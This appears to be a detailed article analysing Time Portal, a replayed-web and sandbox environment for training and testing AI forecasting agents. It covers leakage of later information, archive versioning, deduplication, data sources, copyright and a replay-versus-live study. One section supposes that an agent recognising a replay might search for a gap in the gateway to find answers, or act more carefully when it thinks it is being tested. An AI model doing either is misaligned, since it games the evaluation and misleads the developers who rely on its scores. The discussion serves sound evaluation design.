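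Most other tests become less useful over time. Once their questions and answers are online, they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also practise on similar material. Even ARC needed harder versions after models improved on the first. The answer to a question about next month's election can't be in the training data because it doesn't exist yet. *WorldCup Arena* (2026) uses this advantage by having leading language models forecast a football tournament as it took place, over 39 days. Its summary contrasts this with the usual tests on past events, which need safeguards against memorisation.

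A live event may provide too few questions to compare forecasters. The 2026 World Cup had 104 matches, so one question per match would provide less than a third of the 340 needed to separate the two forecasters above. An agent can also look up the price on a prediction market and get a good forecast without understanding anything. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Copying the crowd would therefore get a respectable score on most subjects, so a fair test has to hide market prices or give credit only for improving on them.

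The weaker claim also applies to only half of Epochal's programme, because it doesn't cover the past questions that Time Portal supplies. Epochal can reasonably use those questions for practice, but to measure what a model has learned from them, the company will need forecasts the model made before anyone knew the answers.

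## How Time Portal shows an agent a past date

Time Portal gives an agent three tools: Search finds web pages, Fetch opens them, and Sandbox is a Linux computer on which the agent can run programs. Agents on today's web use much the same tools, but in Time Portal every request carries a timestamp for the simulated date, as the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech (深科技) explains in *xAI创始成员张国栋新公司亮相* (2026).

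The picture of the interface in Le Monde Informatique shows the chess question and its date, 31 December 1995, but no results. An agent would probably start by sending Search a few words, such as "Kasparov computer match". Search would return a list of pages that were online by that date. The most useful pages would be reports that Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Thought in both of their 1989 games, that he lost a 25-minute game to the program Chess Genius in August 1994, and that a prototype of Deep Blue failed to win the computer championship in Hong Kong in May 1995. The agent would then give Fetch a page's address and get back the page's content as of the simulated date.

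Sandbox takes commands or a short program and returns whatever they print. Here the agent might use it to turn chess ratings into a probability. If a machine's rating is *d* points below its opponent's, its expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Suppose the agent judges the best machine to be 150 points weaker than Kasparov, which gives the machine an expected score of about 0.30. If 40% of games end in draws, the machine wins 10% and loses 50%. Over six games, it has a 47% chance of winning at least one and a 4% chance of winning more than it loses. The agent would answer 0.47 if "beat" means winning a game and 0.04 if it means winning the match.

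An agent would find very little to read at that date, because the archive 量子位 describes begins in 1996. Other reports say it covers more than thirty years, which could include the end of 1995, but the web was tiny then and hardly anyone was saving it. The spring of 1997, just before the rematch, would make a more realistic exercise.

### The latest earlier copy, or nothing

DeepTech points out that a search engine with a date filter wouldn't be enough, because publishers rewrite old pages. A 1995 profile of Kasparov, for example, might now mention his 1997 defeat. Time Portal therefore has to treat a web address as a series of dated versions. TEKIOS's *Epochal es una plataforma de agentes de IA que analiza el internet* (2026) reports that the search system links each address to its versions over time.

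Search also has to match the agent's query against the old versions of pages. If it used the current text, a query for "Deep Blue wins" could bring up the Kasparov profile because of the later paragraph, even if Fetch then opened the 1995 version. The order of the results can leak information too, because a ranking based on today's links would favour a company that later became famous over rivals that looked just as promising at the time. The launch coverage doesn't explain how Time Portal ranks old pages.

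Given an address and a simulated time *T*, Fetch returns the most recent copy of the page saved at or before *T*. If the archive has no such copy, Fetch reports that there is no such page.

By contrast, the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, returns the copy nearest to the requested time, even if that copy is later, according to 量子位. This suits a historian who wants to see roughly what a newspaper's front page looked like in May 2003. 雷峰网 notes that a person browsing old pages won't mind a gap of hours or even days, but that a copy saved just one minute too late can give a forecasting agent the answer.

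Suppose an archive has two copies of a news page, saved at 11:50:00 and 12:01:12, and the simulated time is 12:00:00. The nearest-copy rule picks the later one, because it is 72 seconds away and the earlier one is 600. If the question is about the Bank of England's interest rate, which the bank announces at noon, the later copy's headline could already contain the decision. Time Portal serves the 11:50 copy instead. 量子位 reports that Epochal uses a 72-second gap to illustrate the rule.

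With the nearest-copy rule, an agent requesting a page at a random date between two saved copies would get one saved after that date about half the time, because the later copy is nearer in half of such cases. If the archive saved the page every thirty days, those later copies would be on average about a week past the requested date.

Under Time Portal's rule, the agent misses anything the publisher added to the page between 11:50 and noon, which a reader at the time could have seen. When copies are thirty days apart, the agent gets a version that is fifteen days old on average. Le Monde Informatique reports that Epochal's claim of accuracy to the minute, relayed by 林, applies only to the busiest sites. On a local council's website, the rule still keeps out later information, but the agent may see last month's agenda instead of the current one.

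A reply of "no such page" is also ambiguous, because the page may not have existed yet or the archive may not have saved it. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a carmaker has announced a recall and asks for the company's recall notice. If it gets this reply, it may conclude that there is no recall, even though the notice had been online for a week. The agent has to learn that this reply is weaker evidence that a page doesn't exist than the same reply on the live web.

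Before Epochal, the Memento Project developed a standard way for a browser to ask a server for a page as it existed at a given time, and most public web archives support it. The standard lets each archive decide whether to offer the nearest copy, whether earlier or later, or only an earlier one. OldWeb.today shows old pages in old browsers on the operating systems of the period. It picks the copy closest to the requested date, according to Vice's *this site lets you browse the web like a real human person*. That copy may be from after the requested date, so OldWeb.today would be unsafe for a forecasting test.

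Epochal also has a competitor in Keenable, a company that sells web search to AI developers and offers Time Machine, a tool that searches historical copies of pages. Given that tool and the similar system in the *Agentic Time Machine* paper, it is hard to defend 雷峰网's claim that Time Portal is the industry's first true point-in-time environment for agents if the claim is about search alone. Time Portal's more unusual feature is a whole computer set to the same date as the pages.

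### A computer set to the past

The sandbox is a *microVM*, a small virtual machine that behaves like a separate computer but shares its hardware with many others. Developers often use microVMs to run code they don't trust. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein et al., 2026) describes how the programming platform Replit rebuilt its sandboxes this way, partly for stronger isolation. Each microVM has its own *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which keeps the clock. Lighter kinds of sandbox share one kernel and therefore one clock, so setting one to 2008 would change them all. With microVMs, one agent's clock can be set to 2008 while another's is set to 2019 on the same machine.

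According to 雷峰网, Epochal controls four layers of this computer, beginning with the system clock. Otherwise, the command "date" would show the real date, and a program that counts the days left until an election would give a negative number if the news was from 2008 and the clock was set to 2026.

Epochal also matches the operating system and its tools to the period. The sandbox runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux whose release numbers contain the year and month, so an agent that saw Ubuntu 24.04 could tell that the date wasn't really 2008. Newer software can also contain facts about later events. For example, almost every computer has a database of the world's time zones, and a current copy records that Samoa skipped 30 December 2011 when it moved across the international date line. An agent forecasting in early 2011 whether Samoa would make that change could find the answer in the database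 without opening a web page.

Package managers, which download other software, need the same restriction. The agent can use pip for Python, npm for JavaScript and apt for Ubuntu, but only to install what was available by the simulated date. Suppose the date is 10 January 2020 and the question is whether a new pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan will spread around the world. Today's Python catalogue contains many packages for tracking covid cases, and their names alone would give away the answer. The restriction also helps old software run, because an old program that requires the newest version of a component gets the version that was newest at the time.

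The fourth layer is the network. All traffic from the sandbox goes through Time Portal's gateway, whether the agent uses the download tool curl or a Python program, and the gateway supplies only pages from before the simulated time. Without the gateway, the agent could bypass Search and Fetch by downloading today's news with one line of code. The computer could also contact a time server and reset its clock to the real date.

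These layers are harder to build for early dates. Ubuntu first appeared in 2004, apt in 1998, pip in 2008 and npm in 2010, so none of them existed on the date of the chess question. The launch coverage describes Ubuntu versions that match the period but doesn't explain what Sandbox runs for dates before Ubuntu existed. MicroVMs also rely on virtual devices that became part of Linux only in 2008. To simulate an earlier date, Epochal would probably have to run old tools on a newer kernel, and an agent could discover that by checking the kernel version.

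Realistic old software may not be desirable for training. Python 3 came out in December 2008, and programs written for it often fail on older versions. An agent at a simulated date in September 2008 could spend much of its session repairing code that would run on a modern computer. Reinforcement learning would then reward skill with obsolete tools, which doesn't help an agent forecast next year's events. Modern tools with later facts removed might be better for training, though they would make the simulation less convincing.

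### Connecting an agent

Developers connect their agents to Time Portal through *application programming interfaces* (APIs), fixed sets of requests that one program can send to another. DeepTech reports that Epochal built three APIs, for searching, fetching pages and running the sandbox. Faisal lists a command-line tool, an MCP server, and client libraries (ready-made code that saves developers from writing each request themselves) for the programming languages Python and Rust.

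MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to let AI applications discover and use the tools a server offers. Amazon offers agents live web search through the same protocol. A developer whose agent already uses MCP could therefore replace live search with Time Portal without rebuilding the agent, which makes the two easier to compare.

The developer has to set the simulated date somewhere the agent can't change it. If the agent fills in the timestamp itself, it can request a page from the following year, and Fetch will correctly return the latest copy from before that later time. An agent might do this by accident, for example by using the question's deadline as the timestamp. Each request carries a timestamp, but the reports don't specify who controls it for each connection method.

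### Can the agent tell?

Constantin writes that agents "cannot spot the trick" because the clock, software and downloads all match the past date. 雷峰网 makes the same claim and adds that an agent in this environment cannot cheat. Neither mentions anyone testing this by asking agents whether they thought the date was real.

For the chess question, the claim is almost certainly false. In 1995 no computer program could read a question in plain English, search the web and write a reasoned forecast. A current model has usually learned that it is a language model and that such models came decades later. It has also learned about Deep Blue. Setting the clock to 1995 can't remove what the model has learned, and the same is true to some extent for any date before its training ended.

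Dead links could also reveal the simulation. Old news sites are full of links, and the archive won't have every page they lead to. If it has 70% of them and the gaps are random, the chance that ten links in a row work is about 3%. The live web has dead links too, but they rarely affect half of the day's top stories.

Interactive sites are a bigger problem. An archive can store a page that someone requested at the time, but an airline's booking site creates a new page for each search. If nobody saved the fares from Lisbon to Oslo on a certain day in 2015, Fetch can't return them. The same applies to many maps, share-price charts and public databases, and to anything that needs a login. An agent on the live web could also email an expert and wait for a reply, which is impossible in a replay. These gaps reveal that the agent is in a simulation, and they leave it without evidence that a forecaster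 at the time could have used.

The sandbox itself may contain clues that the date is simulated, such as the name of a processor that came out years later. A computer also checks a website's security certificate against its own clock and normally rejects one that isn't valid yet, so a computer set to 2015 would reject a certificate from 2026. Epochal has to issue certificates with older dates or switch off the check, and an agent that looked closely might notice either. The tools' names and descriptions can also reveal the simulation before the agent opens a page, for example if an MCP server describes a tool as fetching pages "as of a simulated time".

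Epochal could hide many of these clues, and may already do so. To test whether it has succeeded, it could run 100 sessions on the live web and 100 through Time Portal with a simulated date only a few weeks back, and ask the agent each time which kind of session it was in. An agent that was guessing would usually be right between 43% and 57% of the time, while a score of 80% would show that the simulation was easy to recognise. Epochal can't run this test for 2008, because it can't run live sessions on the web of that year.

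In Epochal's published test with 347 market questions, agents made similar errors live and in replays a few weeks later. This is good evidence that Time Portal gave them similar information, but it doesn't show whether they could tell which setting was the replay, because an agent could know that and still make the same forecast in both.

It may not matter much if the agent knows it is in a replay. 雷峰网 argues that a model that recognizes the simulation will answer from memory, which would ruin the training. But remembering the outcome can affect an agent's forecast even if it believes the date, and an agent that knows it is in a replay gains little if it can neither remember the outcome nor look it up. Blocking later information is therefore more important than making the computer look old.

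There is still some reason to make the simulation convincing. An agent that recognises a replay can infer that the answer already exists, so it may look for a gap in the gateway instead of weighing the evidence. If it finds one, reinforcement learning will reward the search. The agent might also be more careful when it thinks it is being tested than in real use, which would make its Time Portal score too high.

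The claim that agents can't tell the date is simulated is most plausible for dates after the model's training cutoff. The model has no memory of what happened next, today's software is nearly the same as the software in use then, and an AI agent browsing the web is not unusual. These dates cover only the last few months or years of a thirty-year archive.

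## How thirty years of web pages are collected, stored and searched

Time Portal can only show an agent pages that somebody saved at the time. 量子位 reports that Epochal tracks more than 7 trillion web addresses, holds more than 1 trillion historical pages and can fetch over 10 billion pages a day. Epochal's launch post gives a less precise figure of trillions of pages.

These figures count different things. A *crawler* is a program that collects web pages by opening one, noting its links and adding them to a list of addresses to visit. The list grows much faster than the crawler can work through it. At 10 billion a day, visiting 7 trillion addresses once would take almost two years. Many addresses lead to dead pages or to articles the crawler has already found elsewhere. In *xAI华人联创创业*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, Li Nan (2026) describes the trillion pages as usable.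 The trillion is therefore probably the number of pages agents can read, and "trillions" is accurate only if it includes addresses that don't lead to a usable page.

Ten billion pages a day is about 116,000 a second. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that gives its data away, collected 2.2 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts in a two-week crawl (*November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Epochal's crawler would collect that many pages in a little over five hours. Li says Epochal's daily total is more than ten times the Wayback Machine's.

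Common Crawl's file sizes also give a rough estimate of the storage a trillion pages would need. After compression, its November pages average about 44 kilobytes, or 3 kilobytes for the text alone. A trillion such pages would fill 44 petabytes, or 3 petabytes as plain text. At $20 per terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, the full pages would cost about $10.6 million a year and the text about $700,000. A fast search index costs more because it needs quicker hardware, but Epochal can probably afford the archive if it keeps mostly text.

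The team says it built Time Portal in 90 days, which is believable for writing the software and loading pages that other people had saved. Fetching 10 billion pages a day for that long would yield 900 billion copies, close to a trillion, but they would all date from 2026, and many would be repeat copies of the same front pages.

According to Li, most pages in the index have only one version, and about 1% have five or more. That 1% includes news front pages, financial bulletins and price boards. Epochal once fetched one busy address 2,082 times in a day and recorded 690 real changes. (Li says the visits were about 48 seconds apart, but 2,082 evenly spaced visits would be 41 seconds apart.) On another page, a rotating banner produced nearly ten thousand false versions in a day, so the engine now keeps at most one version a minute.

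A single saved version of a page is of limited use for replaying the past. Suppose a publisher put an article online in 2005 and Epochal's crawler first saved it in 2026. If Epochal dates the article by the day it was saved, an agent placed in 2010 can't see it. If Epochal uses the 2005 date printed on the page, the agent can see it, but the publisher may have edited the text between 2005 and 2026. Fetch goes by the date of the saved copy. Li describes Search as returning pages already published by the simulated date, which could mean either method. The total of a trillion also isn't broken down by year, and a count by year would be much more useful to a developer who wants to train on 2009.

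### Adding versions without changing old ones

Suppose a news site has a page about a takeover bid, and the publisher rewrites it several times in March.

| Version starts | What the crawler found | End time in a traditional database |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:00 | The companies are in talks | 5 March, 14:10 |
| 5 March, 14:10 | The board rejects the offer | 9 March, 08:30 |
| 9 March, 08:30 | The bidder raises its offer | 20 March, 11:00 |
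| 20 March, 11:00 | The page has gone | None yet |

A traditional database of past versions stores all three columns. When the second version arrives on 5 March, the database has to add a new row and fill in the first row's end time. Every later version requires another update to an old row.

Epochal stores only the first two columns. It doesn't need the third because each version ends when the next one starts. To find the page as of 7 March, the engine takes the latest row that starts on or before that date, which is the one from 5 March. When the crawler fetches a new version on 9 March, the engine adds a row at the bottom, which developers call *append-only* storage. A query for 7 March still returns the same version.

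The last row is what Li calls a tombstone. Without it, a query for 25 March would return the version from 9 March, although the page was no longer online. The tombstone's time is when the crawler found the page missing, and the publisher may have deleted it days earlier.

The new design avoids the most work on pages that change often. A page that changed 690 times in a day would need about 690 corrections to old rows in the traditional design. That design could also leave two versions marked as current if the system crashed after adding a row but before correcting the previous one. 雷峰网 reports that the change removed half the code that managed versions and made queries about twice as fast. DeepTech reports that the time index uses Lance, an open-source format for storing data for AI.

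Append-only storage also makes it easy to add old pages late. If Epochal obtains a copy of the takeover page that another archive saved on 4 March, it can add a row with that start time and change nothing else. An agent that replays 4 March in December could then find a story that was missing when another agent replayed the same day in November. Li says the engine must not change the order of results at random, but that wouldn't prevent this difference. A developer comparing two models would have to run both on the same version of the archive, or Epochal would have to record when it added each row.

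The design complicates search, because a row with no end time doesn't show whether it was still current on a given date. If an agent at 7 March searches for companies in merger talks, the first version of the takeover page matches, even though the board had rejected the offer two days before. The engine therefore has to check for a newer row before it shows the result. Since most pages have only one version, this check should usually be quick.

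### Recognising copies

A news agency's story can appear on hundreds of sites under different headlines. If the search index kept every copy, an agent might get ten links to the same story. 雷峰网 reports that Epochal filters out these duplicates and ignores trivial changes to a page, discarding nearly half of the content.

Epochal recognises copies using *MinHash*, a method Andrei Broder published in 1997. It first cuts each page into overlapping runs of words. A 300-word page, for example, has 296 runs of five words. The overlap *J* between two pages is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both pages. It is 1 for identical pages and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

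A hash function then gives each run a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run, and MinHash keeps the smallest number for each page. Each different run across both pages is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two pages' minimums match if that run is on both pages and differ otherwise, so the chance of a match is exactly *J*.

A single match is weak evidence, so the method repeats this with *k* different hash functions and takes the share of matches as its estimate of *J*. The standard error is

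√(*J*(1 − *J*)/*k*).

With *J* = 0.9 and the common choice of 128 hash functions, this is about 0.027, so the estimate will usually be between 0.85 and 0.95. Each page shrinks to 128 numbers, which take up about half a kilobyte.

Checking every pair among a trillion pages would still take about 5 × 10²³ comparisons. Developers usually avoid this by dividing the 128 numbers into groups, such as 16 groups of 8, and comparing two pages only if they agree on every number in at least one group. Two pages with an overlap of 0.9 have a 43% chance of agreeing on any given group, so only about one such pair in 8,000 is missed. About one in a thousand pairs with an overlap of 0.3 is compared.

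Epochal's own settings aren't public. It rewrote the fingerprint calculation in Rust, a programming language suited to fast software. 雷峰网 reports that the new code uses AVX2, a set of processor instructions that handle several numbers at once. According to 量子位, each processor core now computes fingerprints about ten times faster.

Two pages can have nearly identical text and still contain different news. Companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, in much the same format every quarter, and a filing that reports a profit may differ from one that reports a loss by only a few figures. Li reports that Epochal tells these filings apart by the unique number the SEC gives each one.

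Central banks' statements pose the same problem. Suppose a 300-word statement differs from the previous one by only three words, each in a separate sentence, and one of the changes is from "maintain" to "lower". Each new word alters five runs, so the two statements share 281 runs out of 311, an overlap of 0.90. A system that merged everything above 0.8 would discard the announcement of a rate cut as a duplicate. Epochal may also make an exception for such pages, but Li mentions one only for SEC filings.

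Merging copies can also misdate when a fact became public. Say a local newspaper reports on Monday that a factory will close, and a national site copies the story on Wednesday. If the engine keeps only the national copy, an agent at a simulated date of Tuesday won't find the news, even though it was already public. The agent then practises on a harder question than forecasters faced at the time.

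The opposite mistake, merging two versions that report different facts, is worse. For example, the national site might add a sentence saying that the factory's owner filed for bankruptcy on Wednesday morning. The two versions still overlap heavily, and if the engine keeps the longer one but gives it Monday's date, the agent on Tuesday reads about the bankruptcy a day early.

The safest arrangement would be to keep separate text and dates for every address and have Search group copies only when it displays results, showing the earliest one saved by the simulated date. This takes more space than deleting copies. 雷峰网 writes that the engine filters out copies from other sites, which, taken literally, would also stop Fetch from opening them. Epochal could test for misdating by taking a few thousand announcements with known release times and searching for each one a minute before its release. Any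 result that reveals the announcement is either misdated or a genuine scoop, and a person could check which.

### Making 1998 as quick to search as 2026

Many web archive users want to search the text of old pages, but some archives let the public search only by address. WS-DL's *Summary of "Temporal Search in Web Archives"* (2022), a blog post from a digital-library research group, cites a 2007 survey by the National Library of the Netherlands in which full-text search was the most requested feature. The post describes research by Berberich, who shrank the index by merging neighbouring versions with similar word counts, so that nine versions of a document might become three entries. This works well for historians, but forecasting needs more care because the small difference between two versions might be the first appearance of the word "bankruptcy".

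Epochal had to make a search in 1999 as fast as one in 2026, and Li writes that another goal was to use one index for all dates. A separate index for each year would be simpler, but a page that stayed the same for twelve years would have to be in twelve indexes. A single index is difficult because very few of its pages are from the 1990s. In 1998, Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles estimated that the web had at least 320 million indexable pages and that no search engine covered more than about a third of them.

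雷峰网 reports that Epochal's search engine chooses whether to filter by date or by keyword first according to how many pages there are from the period. Suppose 100 million of the archive's trillion pages are from before 1999, and the word "merger" appears on 2 billion pages across all years. When an agent in 1998 searches for "merger", an engine that starts with the keyword has to check the dates of 2 billion pages, while one that starts with the date only has to look for the word in 100 million. For an agent in 2026, starting with the keyword is better because it cuts the search to 2 billion pages, whereas almost the whole trillion would pass the date filter.

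Keyword search misses relevant pages that use different words, so the engine also has *vector search*. A neural network turns each page into a vector, a list of numbers, and pages with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for "merger" can then find an article that uses "takeover" instead.

Comparing a query with a trillion vectors would be far too slow, so search engines use shortcuts that examine only the most promising ones and sometimes miss a good match. These shortcuts work badly when the simulated date is in 1998, because so few pages are old enough. If one page in 10,000 is old enough, and the engine finds the 1,000 pages closest in meaning and then removes those from after the simulated date, an average of 0.1 pages will be left. The agent would usually get an empty list, even if the archive had several excellent pages. When a period has few pages, Epochal's engine compares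 the query with every vector from that period. 雷峰网 reports that further work doubled the speed of this step.

Vector search might also let later knowledge into the results. A network trained on recent text has learned to associate the "pneumonia of unknown cause" in Wuhan with covid, so it may place early reports of that illness close to pages about pandemics. An agent searching for pandemic risks in the first days of January 2020 would then see those reports first. The pages would all date from before the search, but their ranking would reflect later events. Epochal could measure this effect by comparing the rankings with those from a network trained only on older text.

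The reported speed gains all compare Epochal's engine with its own earlier versions or with a conventional design. None of the reports gives the time an actual search takes. If an agent makes forty searches for each forecast, it would wait 4 seconds in total at a tenth of a second per search, or 80 seconds at two seconds per search, and that difference adds up over millions of practice attempts.

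### Where the old pages came from

Constantin reports that Epochal hasn't explained how it gathered the archive or whether it has licences for the pages. Its founders left xAI in March 2026, so someone else must have saved the pages from the 1990s.

The most obvious candidate is the Internet Archive, the San Francisco non-profit that runs the Wayback Machine. Internet Archive's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025) reports that the archive has saved pages since 1996 and passed one trillion in October 2025. Cybercultural's *2001* (2025) describes how the archive's founder, Brewster Kahle, opened the Wayback Machine to the public on 24 October 2001. He showed a White House page from September 1996 on which President Clinton said that preventing hijackings and terrorist attacks in the air was a priority. An agent making forecasts about terrorism as of summer 2001 would benefit from such a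 page.

Epochal's archive and the Internet Archive both start in 1996 and have about a trillion pages, but this is weak evidence that Epochal's collection came from the Internet Archive. Almost any archive of the early web would start around then, and the two organisations may count pages differently. Copying the collection through the public website would take about 32 years at 1,000 pages a second, so Epochal would have needed a bulk transfer, which neither organisation has announced.

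Common Crawl is a much easier source, because anyone can download its data. It was founded in 2007, according to its *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, so its own crawls contain nothing from the 1990s. Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) counts 339 billion snapshots over 18 years, totalling more than 10 petabytes. Even if Epochal loaded all of them, they would supply about a third of its trillion pages, and fewer after it removed duplicates.

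Old copies from another archive are only as reliable as the dates that came with them. Project Timestamper partly addressed this problem by computing a digital fingerprint of the whole Common Crawl collection and recording it in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is extremely hard to alter. Anyone can now check that a snapshot existed in its present form on 26 September 2026, so any later tampering would be detectable. The record can't prove that a page labelled 2012 was saved in 2012.

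Every archive also has gaps that are hard to measure. A crawler can estimate the total number of sites by crawling the web twice and counting the sites it finds both times, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and seeing how many they catch again. Suppose there are 1,250 sites and each crawl finds 80% of them, or 1,000. About 800 sites will appear in both crawls, and 1,000 × 1,000 / 800 gives the correct total of 1,250. But if a quarter of the sites disappear between the crawls and new ones replace them, the overlap falls to 600 and the estimate rises to 1,667.

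Common Crawl's *Measuring what the crawler sees* describes a model that uses a long series of crawls to distinguish sites the crawler missed from sites that no longer exist. It found that roughly 40% of domains form a persistent core, while the others come and go. An archive built from such crawls will probably cover large, long-lived sites well. Its coverage will be much patchier for short-lived sites, such as one that a local campaign group ran for eight months, even though that site might have been the best source on a local election.

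Long documents can also be incomplete, because Common Crawl cut off files at 1 mebibyte (about a million bytes) until March 2025, when it raised the limit to 5 mebibytes. A company's annual report with photographs can exceed the old limit, so an agent forecasting a bankruptcy in 2019 might get the chairman's letter at the front but miss the notes about debt at the back.

Epochal's choice of which old pages to load could also leak information about the future. Suppose it collected addresses from links on today's web and looked them up in older archives. Today's web has fewer links to companies that failed years ago, so Epochal would load fewer of their old pages. After enough practice questions, an agent placed in 2007 could learn that a bank with surprisingly few pages was likely to fail. Testing a trading rule on a list of today's large firms makes the same mistake. Taking every page from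 each old crawl would avoid this problem.

More recent gaps come from publishers trying to keep their work away from AI companies. In August 2025 Reddit said it would let the Internet Archive save little more than its home page, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the Wayback Machine. By early 2026 *The New York Times* was blocking the Archive's crawler and *The Guardian* had restricted access to its archived articles. Cloudflare, where Epochal's Alex Bocharov used to work, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025.

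These blocks affect the recent months after a model's training cutoff, the period most useful to Epochal. Epochal's own crawler can save pages from 2026 onwards, but publishers can block it too.

### Permission to copy

In the United States, a company that copies protected work without permission can argue *fair use*. Courts consider the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, among other factors. The first rulings on fair use in AI training came in 2025 and concern books and legal summaries, so they apply to Epochal only by analogy.

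Two of them, both from California in June 2025, favour training. In a case brought by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training language models on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that the company had bought. But he found that fair use did not cover the permanent library Anthropic had built from pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided for Meta in a similar case. He said the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and that other plaintiffs might win by showing that AI output was flooding it.

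Training a forecaster looks fairly safe by that standard, since a probability that a bank will fail doesn't replace a newspaper article about the bank. Alsup's ruling makes the source of the copies more important, and Epochal hasn't disclosed whether it has pages that anyone could read for free or articles that someone took from behind a paywall.

A third ruling, from February 2025, is less encouraging. Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to train a competing legal search tool. He rejected fair use partly because the copying threatened Thomson Reuters' market, including a possible market for its material as training data. Many newspapers now sell their articles to AI developers, so they could make a similar argument about an archive that gives developers their old articles for free.

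Time Portal's Fetch also gives customers the content of old pages, which none of those three cases involved. Anthropic and Meta mainly defended copies they had made for their own use. Newspapers charge for access to their past articles, and a customer who can get them from Fetch has less reason to pay. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Internet Archive's lending of scanned books wasn't fair use, partly because its free copies competed with the e-books that publishers license to libraries. I expect a publisher suing Epochal would rely on that decision more than on the training cases.

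Ignoring a website's robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit, may carry less legal risk. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally bypassed an access control by ignoring such files, which he compared to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. His decision didn't settle whether copying the pages infringed copyright.

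Losing a copyright suit could be expensive. American law usually lets owners claim at least $750 for each infringed work they registered in time. Most web pages aren't registered, but large publishers register many of their articles. At the minimum rate, Zhang's reported $100 million would cover about 133,000 works, a tiny fraction of a trillion-page archive.

The risk could extend to Epochal's customers. Li reports that free accounts get 100 searches or fetches and an hour in the sandbox, while enterprise contracts can include the full archive and permission to train models. Epochal can let customers use its own service for training, but it can't waive a newspaper's copyright without the newspaper's agreement. If a court ordered Epochal to remove a publisher's pages, agents would lose access to them at every simulated date, and developers could no longer repeat earlier tests under the same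 conditions.

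## How closely replayed forecasts match live ones

An archive with gaps may still be good enough for practice if an agent using it forecasts much as it would have on the live web at the time. Epochal tested this on 347 questions from Kalshi and Polymarket. Agents first answered them using the live web while the markets were open, and Epochal recorded the error on each question. A few weeks later, after the questions resolved, agents answered them all again under three conditions: with Time Portal set to the time of the original forecast, with the current web, and with no web.

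量子位 reports how strongly the errors in each repeat correlated with the live errors. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no such relation.

| Condition in the repeat | Correlation with live errors | 95% interval | Size of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Portal | 0.98 | 0.975 to 0.984 | No figure given |
| No web | 0.49 | 0.41 to 0.57 | Clearly larger than live |
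| Today's web | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 | Almost zero |

The intervals come from a standard method that assumes the questions are independent. It converts a correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

which has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* questions. For 0.98, *z* is 2.30 with a standard error of 0.054, so its interval runs from 2.19 to 2.40, which converts back to 0.975 and 0.984.

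Market questions are rarely fully independent. An exchange may sell separate contracts on whether inflation will exceed 2.8%, 2.9% and 3.0%, and the same inflation figure settles all three. If Epochal's questions came in groups of five that always moved together, it would have about 70 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 0.968–0.988. That is still narrow, so the choice of questions matters much less than the doubt about what Epochal correlated.

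### Which error, and which model

Constantin writes that the replayed *forecasts* had a 0.98 correlation with the originals, while 量子位 and 雷峰网 write that the *errors* did. The second version is much more likely, given the correlation of 0.16 for agents using today's web. Those agents could look up nearly every answer, so their forecasts were almost identical to the outcomes. If Epochal had correlated forecasts, 0.16 would be roughly the correlation between the live forecasts and the outcomes, and the live agents would have been barely better than guessing. A well-calibrated forecaster with that correlation would have a Brier score of 0.244 on questions that resolve "yes" half the time, against 0.25 for answering 0.5 to everything.

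None of the three accounts specifies whether Epochal used signed, absolute or squared error. If an agent forecasts a probability of 0.7, the signed error is 0.7 when the event doesn't happen and −0.3 when it does. The absolute error drops the minus sign, and the Brier score uses the squared error.

The no-web result suggests that the reported correlations are more likely to be between absolute or squared errors than between signed ones. If the live forecasts were well calibrated and the no-web agents had no information that the live agents lacked, the squared correlation between their signed errors should roughly equal the live Brier score divided by the no-web one. The no-web correlation was 0.49, which squares to 0.24, so web access would have had to cut the Brier score by about three quarters. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark that saves the search results that were available while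 each question was open, giving five models those results cut their Brier scores by only 13% to 27%. Epochal's questions may have been easier to research, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

It is also unclear which model Epochal tested. Constantin, 量子位 and 雷峰网 don't name one, though 雷峰网 writes that the same AIs did the live run and the replay. The high correlation makes that believable, because a different model would probably have made different mistakes. The model's identity matters less here than in a test of forecasting skill. The questions were still open during the live run, so no model available then could have learned the outcomes in training. If Epochal reused the same version, memory leakage can't have helped in the replay either. That makes the comparison a test of search leakage alone, so its result can't be applied to events from before a model's training cutoff.

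### What a correlation can hide

A correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of numbers. Suppose the archive lacked some useful pages and every squared error was 0.03 higher in the replay. The Brier score would worsen from, say, 0.18 to 0.21, but the correlation would still be exactly 1.

The correlation also ignores scale, which is more worrying for a company trying to prevent leaks. If hints from the future moved every forecast halfway towards the outcome, a forecast of 0.6 would become 0.8 when the event happened and 0.3 when it didn't. Each error would be half its live size, so the correlation would again be 1, but the Brier score would fall to a quarter of its live value.

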